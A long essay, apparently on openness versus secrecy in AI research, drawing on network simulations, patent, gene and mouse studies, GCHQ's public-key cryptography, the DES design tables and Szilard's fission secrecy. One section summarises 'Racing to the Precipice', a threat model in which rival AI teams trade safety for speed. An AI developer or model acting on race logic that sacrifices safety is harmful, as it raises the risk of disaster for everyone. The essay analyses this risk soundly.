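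This comparison favours openness because it makes two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that every checker is equally good. Three employees with the weights and training data might each have a 50% chance of finding the mistake, which leaves a 13% chance that all three miss it. Twenty outsiders who see only the published paper might each have a 5% chance, which leaves a 36% chance that they all miss it. A company that publishes a claim but withholds the material behind it gains many checkers, each less likely than an employee to find a mistake.

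Second, the checks have to be independent. If the standard test cannot detect one error in ten, at least 10% of errors will survive no matter how many people use it. Colleagues at one company may overlook the same things because they often share code, data, assumptions and an interest in the product's success. Outsiders can be useful even when each one sees less, because they make different mistakes.

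### When less communication helps

The best-known theoretical case against full sharing concerns reliability rather than profit. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer simulations to show that a community of scientists can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results.

The model can be pictured as doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug works half the time. The new one is either slightly better or slightly worse, and nobody knows which. Each doctor starts with a random opinion and prescribes whichever drug seems better. Doctors then update their opinions on the results of every doctor they are in contact with, using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Zollman compared groups in which everyone sees everyone's results with groups arranged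 in a ring, where each doctor sees only two neighbours' results.

The fully connected groups agreed sooner but were more likely to agree on the worse drug. If the first patients on the new, better drug happen to do badly, everyone hears about it and may switch back to the old one. Nobody then tests the new drug, so no further evidence can correct the mistake. In a ring, the bad news reaches only a few people at first. Others keep using the new drug, and their later results can persuade the doubters to return to it.

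Applied to AI, this result would make secrecy somewhat less worrying. If every company had read the same discouraging paper on a method for explaining models, all of them might have abandoned the method. A company that never saw the paper might persist and find that the method works. In *Communication Norms and the Collective Cognitive Performance of 'Invisible Colleges'*, David (1997) models how scientists come to agree and warns that a consensus formed through a communication network is not enough to establish that a claim is true.

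The effect depends on the numbers Zollman chose. He had set the success rate of the better option at 0.501, against 0.5 for the alternative. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations, raising that rate in steps to as much as 0.7. It also tried groups of 4 to 100 people and varied how much data each person collected per round, running every combination at least 10,000 times. Sparse communication made the group more reliable only when there were few researchers, each collected little data at a time, and the two options were nearly equal; otherwise, it just slowed learning.

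The size of the difference matters because it determines how often results are misleading. A doctor who gives 1,000 patients a drug with a true success rate of 0.501 will see fewer than 500 successes about 46% of the time, so misleading results are almost as common as accurate ones. With a success rate of 0.55, fewer than one in 1,000 such trials would mislead. There are then hardly any misleading results to keep from spreading, and doctors who hear the news late go on using the worse drug for longer.

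Research on advanced AI might fall inside the narrow range. Only a few companies can train frontier models, each can afford only a limited number of full training runs, and two explanations of a model's behaviour may be difficult to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues do not deny that such situations exist, but they argue that a model like Zollman's shows what might happen in a real community, and that people should be confident the conditions hold before acting on it. They add that a community with a hard problem can be helped in other ways, without the drawbacks of reduced communication. One of Zollman's later results suggests a way to do this, because it shows that researchers who are harder to persuade can maintain a range of views even when they see all the results. A funder could seek the same effect by paying several teams to pursue rival approaches and requiring all of them to publish.

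Trade secrecy also differs from a sparse network. In Zollman's ring, each person shares every result with two neighbours, so a successful idea can eventually reach everyone. A company that never publishes a finding breaks the ring. Its rivals cannot learn that it succeeded where they gave up, and it cannot learn from their successes either. A six-month embargo on papers is closer to Zollman's model because it slows the spread of results without stopping it.

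The researchers in the simulations also report all their results, good or bad. A company that publishes its successes and hides its failures produces biased evidence, and readers who take it at face value will become too confident no matter how many others they talk to. The simulations also assume that communication runs in both directions. In practice, as an article in the science magazine Nautilus points out, industry can learn and profit from academic findings, while academics are often unable to learn from industry.

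Secrecy also doesn't guarantee the variety that made Zollman's sparse groups more reliable. The doctors in his model differ because they start with different opinions and see different results. AI companies hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same public papers and copy the products that sell. They could hide their results from one another and still all be trying the same approach, as in the calculation with four groups and 100 ideas, but with more overlap.

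Bright and Heesen go further in *To Be Scientific Is To Be Communist* and propose that the norm of sharing distinguishes science from other kinds of research. They consider commercial research distinct from academic research and often inferior as a source of knowledge. They define science this way because work has to be open to public scrutiny and evaluation. Nothing in Zollman's simulations contradicts that reason, whether or not the definition is a good one.

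### What racing does to quality and safety

Racing to publish first can lower the quality of research, even when everyone eventually publishes. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied this in *Race to the Bottom* (2025), using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists deposit the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. The archive suits this question because it includes objective measures of each structure's quality. Hill and Stein reasoned that a scientist who spends longer on a structure improves it but runs a greater risk that someone else will publish first. The most important structures attract the most competitors, so the two economists expected scientists to rush those the most.

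As predicted, structures that looked more promising in advance drew more competition, and scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among researchers whose jobs made them less concerned with publishing first, which suggests that rivalry was at least part of the cause. Hill and Stein studied protein structures, for which quality is relatively easy to score. Their reasoning would also apply to an AI company deciding how long to test a model before release, but no comparable archive exists for measuring the size of the effect.

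Openness can make a race more intense. The laser paper helped Schawlow and Townes's competitors and drew new ones in, and some people fear that similar competition in AI would lead companies to neglect safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this danger in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team with the most capability left wins, and the amount it gave up is the probability that the result is not a disaster. Teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which the researchers call enmity. At 0, a team is just as happy if a rival succeeds safely, and at 1 it sees no value in a rival's success.

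When two teams know each other's capabilities, the team behind can overtake the leader only by accepting a safety level lower than the leader's by at least the size of the lead. That is only worth doing if it dislikes losing enough to accept the extra risk. The leader can therefore choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, it can choose a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If the leader publishes a training method and its lead shrinks to 0.2, that safety level falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. With an enmity of 0.2 or less, the same small lead would allow complete safety.

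Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that information increases the danger, because teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, or even their own. Additional teams and greater enmity between them can also increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. These results suggest that disclosure can do harm, since rivals can use published test scores to judge how close the race is.

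Bostrom drew finer distinctions a year later in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought more openness would be mostly beneficial in the short term. Over the longer term, he considered it plausibly good for developers to be open about their safety measures and goals, but he thought openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could make the race closer. In a close enough race, a developer might be unable to win if it used any safety method that slowed it down. In practice his categories overlap, as safety and capabilities research do.

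The 2016 model also assumes that a team can make its system safer just by giving up some capability. If nobody yet knows what would make the system safe, a larger lead helps less, and another group's published account of how such systems fail could prevent more harm than the lost lead would cause. The calculations in *Racing to the Precipice* do not include the possibility that a team learns about safety from a rival.

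## Measured effects of secrecy on later research

Economists have measured how secrecy affects later research by studying patents, genes and laboratory mice. They cannot simply compare hidden discoveries with published ones, because people choose what to hide. A company may keep back its best ideas, which would have inspired a lot of work if published, or it may never write up its minor ones. The most informative studies therefore use natural experiments, such as a war or a new law.

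### How much follow-on work disappears

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret, about one in 25 patent applications. The orders covered technologies including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. An inventor who disobeyed could lose the patent and, from 1941, go to prison for up to two years. The government cancelled almost all the orders on November 30, 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) used this mass release to study follow-on work, the later research or invention that builds on an earlier result. The study excluded the atomic bomb project, whose patents stayed secret.

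Gross compared inventions kept secret for a long time with those kept secret briefly. Comparing secret inventions with all others would have made secrecy look helpful, because officials had picked out important inventions, which later patents eventually cited more than one and a half times as often as others from the same field and year. A 1940 application placed under a secrecy order took about two and a half years longer than usual to become a patent, while one from 1945 took hardly any longer. His main measure of follow-on work was whether any later patent cited the invention. At the time, these citations came mostly from patent examiners, who listed earlier patents that resembled a new application. A citation therefore suggests that the inventions were related, but not that the later inventor had read the earlier patent.

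Among companies outside the government's wartime research programme, secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than comparable public ones ever to be cited. Secret patents from 1945 were about 6.4 points more likely to be cited, as one would expect of important inventions that soon became public. Gross estimates from this difference that the longer secrecy reduced a patent's chance of ever being cited by 13 points. He found an effect on whether a patent received its first or second citation, but could not detect one on the chance of receiving many.

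Companies inside the research programme showed no such loss, and neither did the full sample. These companies could ask for permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, and they had the government as a customer. Sharing within a trusted group may have protected their follow-on work, though the data cannot separate that effect from the benefit of a guaranteed buyer. The Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947, so citation counts also miss earlier follow-on work. Gross therefore tracked 561 new words from the titles of wartime patents by companies outside the programme. Inventors made less use of words from secret patents filed in 1940, but not of words from those filed in 1943 and 1944.

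Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found a loss of later research on human genes, although the information she studied was restricted rather than fully secret. The publicly funded Human Genome Project posted its gene sequences online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, competed with it and published a draft of the human genome in 2001. For 1,682 genes, Celera had the only sequence until the public project produced its own in 2002 or 2003. Anyone could view Celera's data for free, and academics could use them in non-commercial research and publish the results. But nobody could redistribute the data, and a company needed a licence to sell anything based on them. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access.

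By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on how each Celera gene affects a person's traits or health, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. Laboratories offered a diagnostic test for about 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. Part of this gap arose because the public project had given priority to genes of known medical importance, rather than from the restrictions. After adjusting for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, Williams still found reductions of around 20 to 30% in research and product development.

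Williams then looked only at Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict which year it was sequenced. Publications on each group rose in the year its sequences became public. Once both groups were public, they attracted papers at a similar rate, but scientists still knew less about the genes sequenced in 2003. She could not rule out that scientists lost a year of research for each extra year of restriction and never made it up.

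Wartime patents with a shorter period of secrecy were more likely to be cited by patents filed three or four years later, but the advantage faded among patents filed after that. Gross concludes that inventors skipped a generation of follow-on work and then carried on, rather than permanently forgetting the secret inventions. A delay in disclosure can therefore leave a field behind even after the secrets come out, because researchers return to their normal pace but don't make up the lost time.

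Licence negotiations may explain why restrictions as mild as Celera's had any effect. Companies usually negotiated a licence after they had spent the money to develop a genetic test, which weakened their bargaining position. Williams thinks this may have discouraged some companies from starting. A closed AI model is more like a Celera gene than a secret patent because outsiders can use it on the developer's terms. But users cannot see the model's weights, whereas scientists could read the whole sequence of a Celera gene.

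Williams does not claim that the world would have been better off without Celera. After the company entered the race, the public project moved its target for finishing the genome from 2005 to 2003. If Celera entered because it expected to sell access, and its entry meant the whole genome was sequenced sooner, the restrictions may have done more good than harm. She suggests that a government or foundation could have secured both faster sequencing and open data by paying Celera a lump sum to release its data.

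### Companies under secrecy orders

The secrecy orders changed what companies worked on after the war. Gross compared companies' prewar and postwar patents according to the share of their wartime applications that were under orders. Outside the research programme, a company with all its applications in a technical field under orders was about 40 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than one with hardly any. The gap was still about 25 points in 1956–60. Companies with fewer than 20 patents before the war reacted more strongly than large ones.

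Some of these companies may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks it more likely that their research changed, because large companies should have reacted most if companies had only switched from patents to trade secrets. Secrecy gives a frontier developer less reason to abandon a subject than the wartime orders gave these companies, because the orders took away an inventor's profits as well as the freedom to publish.

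Product catalogues from the chemical company Du Pont show that secrecy orders delayed sales. Gross searched them for chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical catalogue. Almost none of the terms from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly. Other companies may have sold substitutes in the meantime, so customers did not necessarily lose as much as the inventors.

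The orders also kept the inventions out of public view, as the government intended. Gross traced the new words through other patents and books scanned by Google. Until 1945, the use of words from secret patents grew no faster than the use of words from public ones. It then jumped and stayed higher for at least a decade. This is evidence against the view that important knowledge soon spreads whatever its owner does. But the evidence comes from wartime, when people could be imprisoned for talking and companies could not sell the secret products, which kept rivals from taking them apart. Counting words would also miss anyone who made the same discovery but gave it another name, or who learned the secret and told nobody.

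### Duplicated invention

When groups hide their work, they may repeat one another's, as in the calculation with four groups and 100 ideas. A change in American patent law allowed economists to look for such duplication among real inventors. Before the change, US applicants could keep an application secret until they received the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventors Protection Act required the Patent Office to publish most applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on November 29, 2000. *Patent Publication And Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018) estimates that this shortened the average period of secrecy by about two years.

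Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, measured duplication by counting patent examiners' rejections. Suppose one company patents a hinge and another, unaware of it, applies for a patent on almost the same hinge. The examiner rejects all or part of the second application, citing the earlier patent. If inventors avoid duplicating inventions they can read about, a patent that becomes public sooner should lead to fewer of these rejections. The American records begin only in 2008, so the researchers also used European ones, which go back to 1977.

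They made three comparisons:

| Comparison | Rejections after the law |
|---|---|
| US patents filed in the month before the law took effect and the month after | About 10–13% fewer in the US, 5–10% fewer in Europe |
| US and European patents on the same invention, before and after the law | About 7% fewer in Europe |
| Patents filed only in the US and those also filed abroad, before and after the law | About 4–5% fewer in the US, 3–4% fewer in Europe |

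The last comparison probably understates the effect. It treats inventions with a foreign application as unaffected by the law, because foreign offices already published them after 18 months, but rejections based on those patents fell too. Lück and colleagues suggest that inventors and examiners had paid less attention to foreign publications than to American ones. About 15% of applicants who filed only in the United States used an option in the law to keep their applications secret until the patent was granted. Rejections based on their patents did not fall significantly compared with those based on similar patents from before the law. That supports the idea that publication, rather than some other change in 2000, caused the fall in rejections.

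A rejected application is an imperfect sign of wasted research, because lawyers may have read the newly published applications and dropped overlapping claims after their clients had already done the work. Lück and colleagues saw no fall in research spending or in the number of patents. They estimate that the law saved lawyers, inventors and examiners millions of hours if research stayed the same, and that it could have been worth billions of dollars a year if inventors put the effort into new problems instead. They also cite work by Hegde and his co-authors that suggests research did change direction. After the law, very similar inventions became less alike and very different ones more alike, perhaps because close rivals moved away from each other's work while inventors in more distant areas borrowed from it.

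Under the law, inventors could still keep their work secret until 18 months after they applied, so the drop in rejections measures only part of the duplication that secrecy causes. AI companies never have to publish their training methods, so they could be duplicating far more work, but nobody has comparable records of their failed and repeated experiments.

### New people and new questions

In 1994 Klaus Rajewsky's laboratory in Cologne created a mouse in which researchers could switch on a mutation at a chosen time and in a chosen type of cell. He expected laboratories worldwide to use it and never thought of patenting it. But Jaffe reports in *Ongoing Battle Over Transgenic Mice* that it spread more slowly than Rajewsky had hoped. DuPont controlled the patents on the technique, known as Cre-lox, and on another for making mice prone to cancer. It placed strict conditions on academic use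 and claimed rights over discoveries that researchers might make with the mice.

In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, reached two agreements with DuPont, one on Cre-lox mice and one on OncoMouse. Academic scientists could use the mice under a simple, free licence, and DuPont gave up its claims on their later discoveries. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier of research mice, could breed and distribute them. Russo's *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements* reports that the Cre-lox agreement followed months of complaints and affected hundreds of scientists. Commercial users still had to deal with DuPont, and NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement* stressed that the company could continue to earn money from them.

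In *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), Murray, Aghion and colleagues studied what scientists did with this access. Researchers who use a type of engineered mouse normally cite the paper that first described it. Their 2009 draft describes a sample of more than 2,000 such papers, about a tenth of them on mice that the agreements covered. Murray and colleagues compared the change in citations to the papers on covered mice with the change for mice that scientists had made by other methods or that had mutated naturally.

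Follow-on research increased significantly. Williams, citing an earlier version of the study, puts the increase at 20 to 40%. Most of the new citations came from researchers or institutions that had not cited the paper before. The mice also appeared in a wider range of journals and in papers with keywords not previously linked to them. Cre-lox mice had been hard to obtain, and the agreement on them led to more basic research. Scientists could already get the cancer-prone mice but needed further licences as their work moved towards applications. For these mice, the increase was in applied research.

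Zollman's simulations suggested that limited communication could help a community keep pursuing several approaches. Among mouse geneticists, however, easier access increased the variety of research. This may be because the simulated groups have a fixed membership, whereas the access agreements attracted people with new questions. Outside researchers could similarly add variety to AI research, where employees of a few companies choose most of the questions that can be studied using a model's weights or training data.

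Murray and colleagues report in the published version that openness did not reduce the number of new engineered mice scientists created. This partly eases the worry that people stop producing things they have to share. But DuPont acquired its patents before anyone expected the agreements, so the study cannot show whether a company would have invested in the technology if it had known that academics would get it free.

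Before the internet, patents were public, but an American inventor who wanted to read them often had to travel to a library that held them. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, found that when a new patent library opened, local patenting rose by 8 to 20% compared with similar regions. The effect was strongest in technologies where patents explain more, which suggests that inventors benefited from the technical content. An AI company's vague description of its training data would presumably help other researchers much less than the data itself or a precise account of how the company filtered it.

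### Refused requests and lower pay

Counts of follow-on patents and papers do not show whether other scientists could check the original result. Campbell, Clarridge and colleagues surveyed American university geneticists about this in *Data Withholding in Academic Genetics* (2002). Of those who had asked other academics for data, materials or information behind a published result, 47% had been refused at least once in the previous three years. Among geneticists, 28% said that refusals had left them unable to confirm published research.

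Colleagues had refused only about 10% of all requests. Even a low refusal rate can affect many scientists, because someone who makes six requests, each with a 10% chance of failure, has a 47% chance of at least one refusal. Of the geneticists who admitted withholding data, 80% said it would have taken too much effort to produce what the other person wanted, and 53% said they were protecting their own ability to publish. People may find it easier to admit to being busy than to being secretive. Still, the answers support Heesen's point that credit for publication does little to make scientists share the material behind a paper. These academics had no product to sell, so commercial competition cannot explain all withholding.

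Scientists' wish to publish works against secrecy. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared the job offers each biologist had received from companies and found that companies that let their scientists publish tended to offer less pay. Comparing offers to the same person matters because the best scientists can get both high pay and more freedom, which can hide this trade-off in comparisons between people. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) similarly argue that universities can hire scientists for less than companies can, but have less control over what they work on.

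A company that bans publication therefore has to pay higher salaries, though the extra cost may be small for a frontier developer. If the right to publish is worth $50,000 a year to each of 500 researchers, a complete ban would cost the company $25 million a year, far less than the cost of building a leading system.

### Counts of papers, and a faster technology

Patents, papers and products are only partial measures of understanding. An inventor can patent a device that works without knowing why it works, and 20 papers may explain less than one good paper. Williams comes closest to measuring understanding, because she also recorded whether scientists had found any link between a gene and a trait. While Celera's restrictions lasted, a gene was 8.3 percentage points less likely to have a known link, a reduction of about 22% from the average. Knowing of a link is still a modest form of understanding,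 since scientists can establish that a gene affects a disease long before they know how.

The studies also measure losses relative to work that remained open. Scientists put off by Celera's terms may have worked on other genes instead, and if so, genetics as a whole lost less than the 20 to 30% measured for Celera's genes. Gross could not establish the total effect of the wartime orders either, because the fields with the most secrecy grew quickly both before and after the war. AI researchers may have less unrestricted work of the same kind to turn to, since the most capable models all belong to companies that withhold something.

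None of the studies concerns a technology that changes as fast as AI. The wartime orders and Celera's restrictions lasted up to a few years, and other people could still study the same inventions and genes afterwards. An AI company may withdraw a model before outsiders catch up, and the chance to study it could then be lost permanently. Rapid change could also make a secret obsolete sooner, if rivals find a better method before the old one becomes public. The percentages from patents, genes and mice do not show which effect is larger.

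## Government secrecy in cryptography and nuclear fission

The studies of patents, genes and mice measured averages across many discoveries, so they can't show how well a single closed group understood what it was hiding. Historians can examine that question in cryptography, the science of secret codes, and in nuclear physics. In both fields a small group was years ahead of everyone else, and enough documents are now public to compare what insiders and outsiders knew at the time.

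### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to need a shared secret key, which told them how to scramble the text and restore it. By the 1960s, armed forces used so many keys that they struggled to manage them. James Ellis worked on this problem for GCHQ, a British intelligence agency. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalled that everyone, including him, had thought it obvious that secure communication required some secret knowledge.

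Ellis changed his mind after reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone. It described a scheme in which the person receiving a call adds noise to the line and then subtracts it. An eavesdropper hears only noise, and the caller needs no secret. Ellis wondered whether coded text could work in a similar way. One night in bed, he proved within a few minutes that it could, at least in principle.

*Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* explains the idea with padlocks. Bob leaves open padlocks at every post office and keeps the only key. Alice puts her message in a box and snaps one of his padlocks shut. Anyone can lock the box, but only Bob can open it, and he never has to send anyone his key. Ellis had shown that a mathematical version of the padlock could exist, but he could not make one.

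In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, devised a way to encrypt messages using a number that the recipient announces publicly. He needed a calculation that was easy to do and hard to undo, and he chose multiplying two prime numbers. Suppose the recipient picks 3 and 5 and announces their product, 15. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the 15th power, which gives 32,768, then divides by 15 and transmits the remainder, 8. Because the recipient knows the two primes, they can work out that cubing reverses this. The cube of 8 is 512, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 15. Anyone can split 15 into 3 and 5, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to split the product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long.

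Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson found a different method. Two people agree on a number in public. Each raises it to a secret power and sends the result to the other, then raises the number they receive to their own secret power. Both end up with the same number, which they can use as a key because an eavesdropper cannot easily calculate it.

GCHQ shared Cocks's idea with allied agencies and kept it from everyone else. In the United States, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman came up with the general idea and Williamson's method, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman then found a close relative of Cocks's method, now known as RSA. The dates in Ellis's history give the disclosure lag for each discovery:

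| Discovery | Internal GCHQ paper | Open publication | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | January 1970 | June 1976 | About 6½ years |
| Encryption with two large primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Agreeing on a key in public | August 1976, though Williamson thought of it earlier | November 1976 | At least 3 months |

The public did not learn that GCHQ had been first until December 1997, 24 years after Cocks's discovery. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) reported that experts believed the agency's claim, and *Going to war over prime numbers*, in Times Higher Education, reported that Diffie did too. By then the delay mattered mainly to the subject's history, because outsiders had been using and studying the mathematics for two decades.

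### Whether GCHQ saw what it was worth

Schneier argues that GCHQ had the mathematics but never understood its significance. He writes that soldiers communicate through a chain of command, so a military agency had little reason to think about strangers who need to exchange messages. He adds that the British missed digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message.

Ellis started from the problem of managing keys, so Schneier goes too far when he claims that GCHQ did not see its discovery as a way to manage them. The claim about signatures is harder to judge, because Ellis deliberately left specific applications out of his history.

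A milder version of the criticism fits what Cocks remembers. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he says he had no idea how important his method would become, because hardly anyone outside governments worked on cryptography. GCHQ seriously considered using the method to save money but decided it was too expensive, and Cocks thinks that was correct at the time. It would have needed special hardware and still been very slow. In 1976 Williamson estimated that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. GCHQ seems to have understood its discovery well as a tool for its own work, but it did not foresee cheap computers or online shopping.

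GCHQ was also unsure whether the discovery was sound. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, Williamson (1976) told his colleagues that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" because he could not prove that his method was secure. He suggested a shortcut that seemed too good to be true and, finding no flaw himself, asked others to look for one. He also regretted that he lacked the background to understand the open research on how many steps a calculation requires. Three months later, Diffie and Hellman published essentially the same method, so anyone in the world could try to break it. Williamson needed that help, but GCHQ's secrecy had prevented him from asking outsiders for it.

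The agency was slow to find a practical method for a related reason. Some colleagues had thought Ellis's idea was crazy, and nobody had made much progress in more than three years. Cocks found a solution in an evening, within six weeks of joining. He says it helped that he didn't realise how many people had already failed. One lucky newcomer is weak evidence, but his story resembles what happened with engineered mice, where easier access brought in people with new questions.

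Secrecy had one advantage inside the agency. Cocks told Chalkdust that GCHQ staff shared half-finished ideas more readily than academics do, because they cared more about solving a problem than about who solved it. By removing the prospect of public credit, GCHQ achieved among a few colleagues the kind of early sharing that Strevens thought scientists would need a contract to achieve.

GCHQ could read everything that outsiders published, but this did not keep it well informed about their work. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the history centre of the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes a classified paper that Ellis wrote in July 1976. Ellis had seen Diffie and Hellman's first proposal and thought they had little idea how to make it work, but they worked it out a month later. Cocks learned about RSA only when he happened to read an article in *Scientific American*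 over lunch. He later helped set up an institute where academics spend half their time on problems that GCHQ chooses, because he thought the agency needed ideas from people who kept up with current research.

### The unexplained tables in the Data Encryption Standard

The designers of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), unlike GCHQ, published their invention, but they kept the reasons for its design secret. A team at IBM developed DES around 1974, after a bank asked for a way to protect the messages its cash machines sent. The US government adopted it as a national standard in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds with a secret 56-bit key. In each round, each of eight lookup tables replaces a group of six bits with a group of four. The government published the whole procedure, including every entry in the tables, but nobody explained how IBM had chosen the entries.

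Many people suspected that DES had a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let someone who knew about it read the messages. The NSA, which had an interest in reading other people's messages, had advised IBM on the design. In 1976 a Stanford group that included Diffie and Hellman examined the tables and worked out several of the rules they followed. But this could not settle the suspicion, since a rule that protects against an attack unknown to outsiders can look just like one that creates a trap door. Testing DES against every known attack would not help either, because the designer of a good trap door would make sure DES passed.

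The tables were in fact a defence against differential cryptanalysis. In this attack, the attacker gets the machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The machine combines the same secret key with both messages, so the key cancels out of the difference between them. If the tables pass on some differences more often than others, the attacker can follow a likely pattern through the rounds and use the results to deduce parts of the key.

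Don Coppersmith, who had helped design the tables, disclosed how IBM had made this difficult in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). One of the team's rules ensured that no table would turn a given difference into the same result for more than 8 of the 32 possible pairs. Others forced a difference to spread to many tables. The attacker's best remaining pattern gets through two rounds about 1 time in 234. To break DES, it has to do this six times in a row, which happens about once in 160 trillion attempts. The attacker therefore needs roughly that many messages of their choosing encrypted with the secret key.

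Outsiders discovered the attack gradually. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Biham and Shamir then applied it to DES in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990). They could break an eight-round version in a few minutes on a personal computer, and versions with up to 15 rounds faster than by trying every key. IBM had known about the attack by 1974, so the disclosure lag was about 16 years, much longer than for the discoveries at GCHQ. During that time, other companies designed ciphers without knowing about an attack that IBM and the NSA understood.

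Coppersmith explains that IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA because the attack worked on many ciphers and publishing it would have reduced the American lead over other countries. His account settled why the tables looked as they did. He was defending his own work, but readers could check the tables against his rules and try the attack themselves, which Biham and Shamir's paper had made possible four years earlier.

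Coppersmith's writing could not rule out that he was keeping another secret. Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* reports that Shamir challenged him to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since then. Coppersmith did not answer. He may have known of one, or he may have had a policy of never discussing the subject.

Even with a strong team and advice from the NSA, IBM did not think of every way to attack DES. Mitsuru Matsui, a Japanese cryptographer, later developed linear cryptanalysis, which needs about a tenth as much text as differential cryptanalysis and does not require the attacker to choose it. As far as Coppersmith could remember, the designers had not used the rule that would have best protected DES against linear cryptanalysis. DES still withstood the attack because gathering that much text was harder than trying every key.

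### Szilard's campaign to stop publication

The physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep nuclear research secret before any government asked scientists to. Scientists had just discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. If each split released more neutrons, they might split further nuclei in a chain reaction and make an enormously powerful bomb possible. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard raised the need for secrecy in early 1939 with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied, "Nuts!"

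By the middle of March, experiments at Columbia had shown that fission releases neutrons. Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back the results, and Szilard and his friends won over the editor of the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, as well as other laboratories and leading British physicists. Under their plan, scientists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

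Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the secrecy pact. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement that two refugees seemed to have started. If others published first, the French might also lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. An inaccurate press release had convinced them that the most important results were already leaking out in America. On April 22 they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, which began to support research on nuclear energy.

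This was a prisoner's dilemma like the one Strevens describes, except that cooperating meant withholding results and the temptation was to publish. A single refusal broke the agreement, and Columbia's physicists then asked the *Physical Review* to print their papers as well.

A second attempt succeeded a year later. In February 1940 Szilard finished a detailed study of how a nuclear reactor might work and asked the *Physical Review* not to print it. He persuaded several colleagues to withhold papers too, including Louis Turner, who had described how a reactor could make the element now called plutonium. In June two physicists at Berkeley published a key step towards plutonium without realising its importance, and other scientists protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee he chaired. Within a few weeks the committee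 controlled everything American physicists published on fission, without government involvement.

Germany's defeat of France had made physicists more willing to accept Breit's plan to delay publication. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier. Breit also protected physicists' credit for their work by promising to publish their papers eventually with the original dates. Szilard had suggested paying young physicists extra because they were giving up publications that would have established their reputations.

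APS News (2024) describes a 1946 statement that the US Army wished to relax its wartime restrictions on scientific information, so papers that the committee held back in 1940 may have been delayed by about six years. But more than one group knew some of what was hidden. Between June 1939 and February 1940, according to Weart, groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union worked out that a reactor would run if they could find a suitable material to slow the neutrons. None of them published this result.

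### What the silence revealed

Anyone could see that the fission papers had disappeared. A wartime article in TIME reported that American science had adopted "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one.

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. In 1942, while serving in the Red Army, Flerov noticed that recent foreign journals no longer contained articles on nuclear physics. According to a short biography, Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one too. American physicists had also failed to respond to his discovery in print. The bookseller JF Ptak Science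 Books quotes Igor Golovin, a Soviet scientist, who said this silence helped convince his country that the Americans were developing the bomb.

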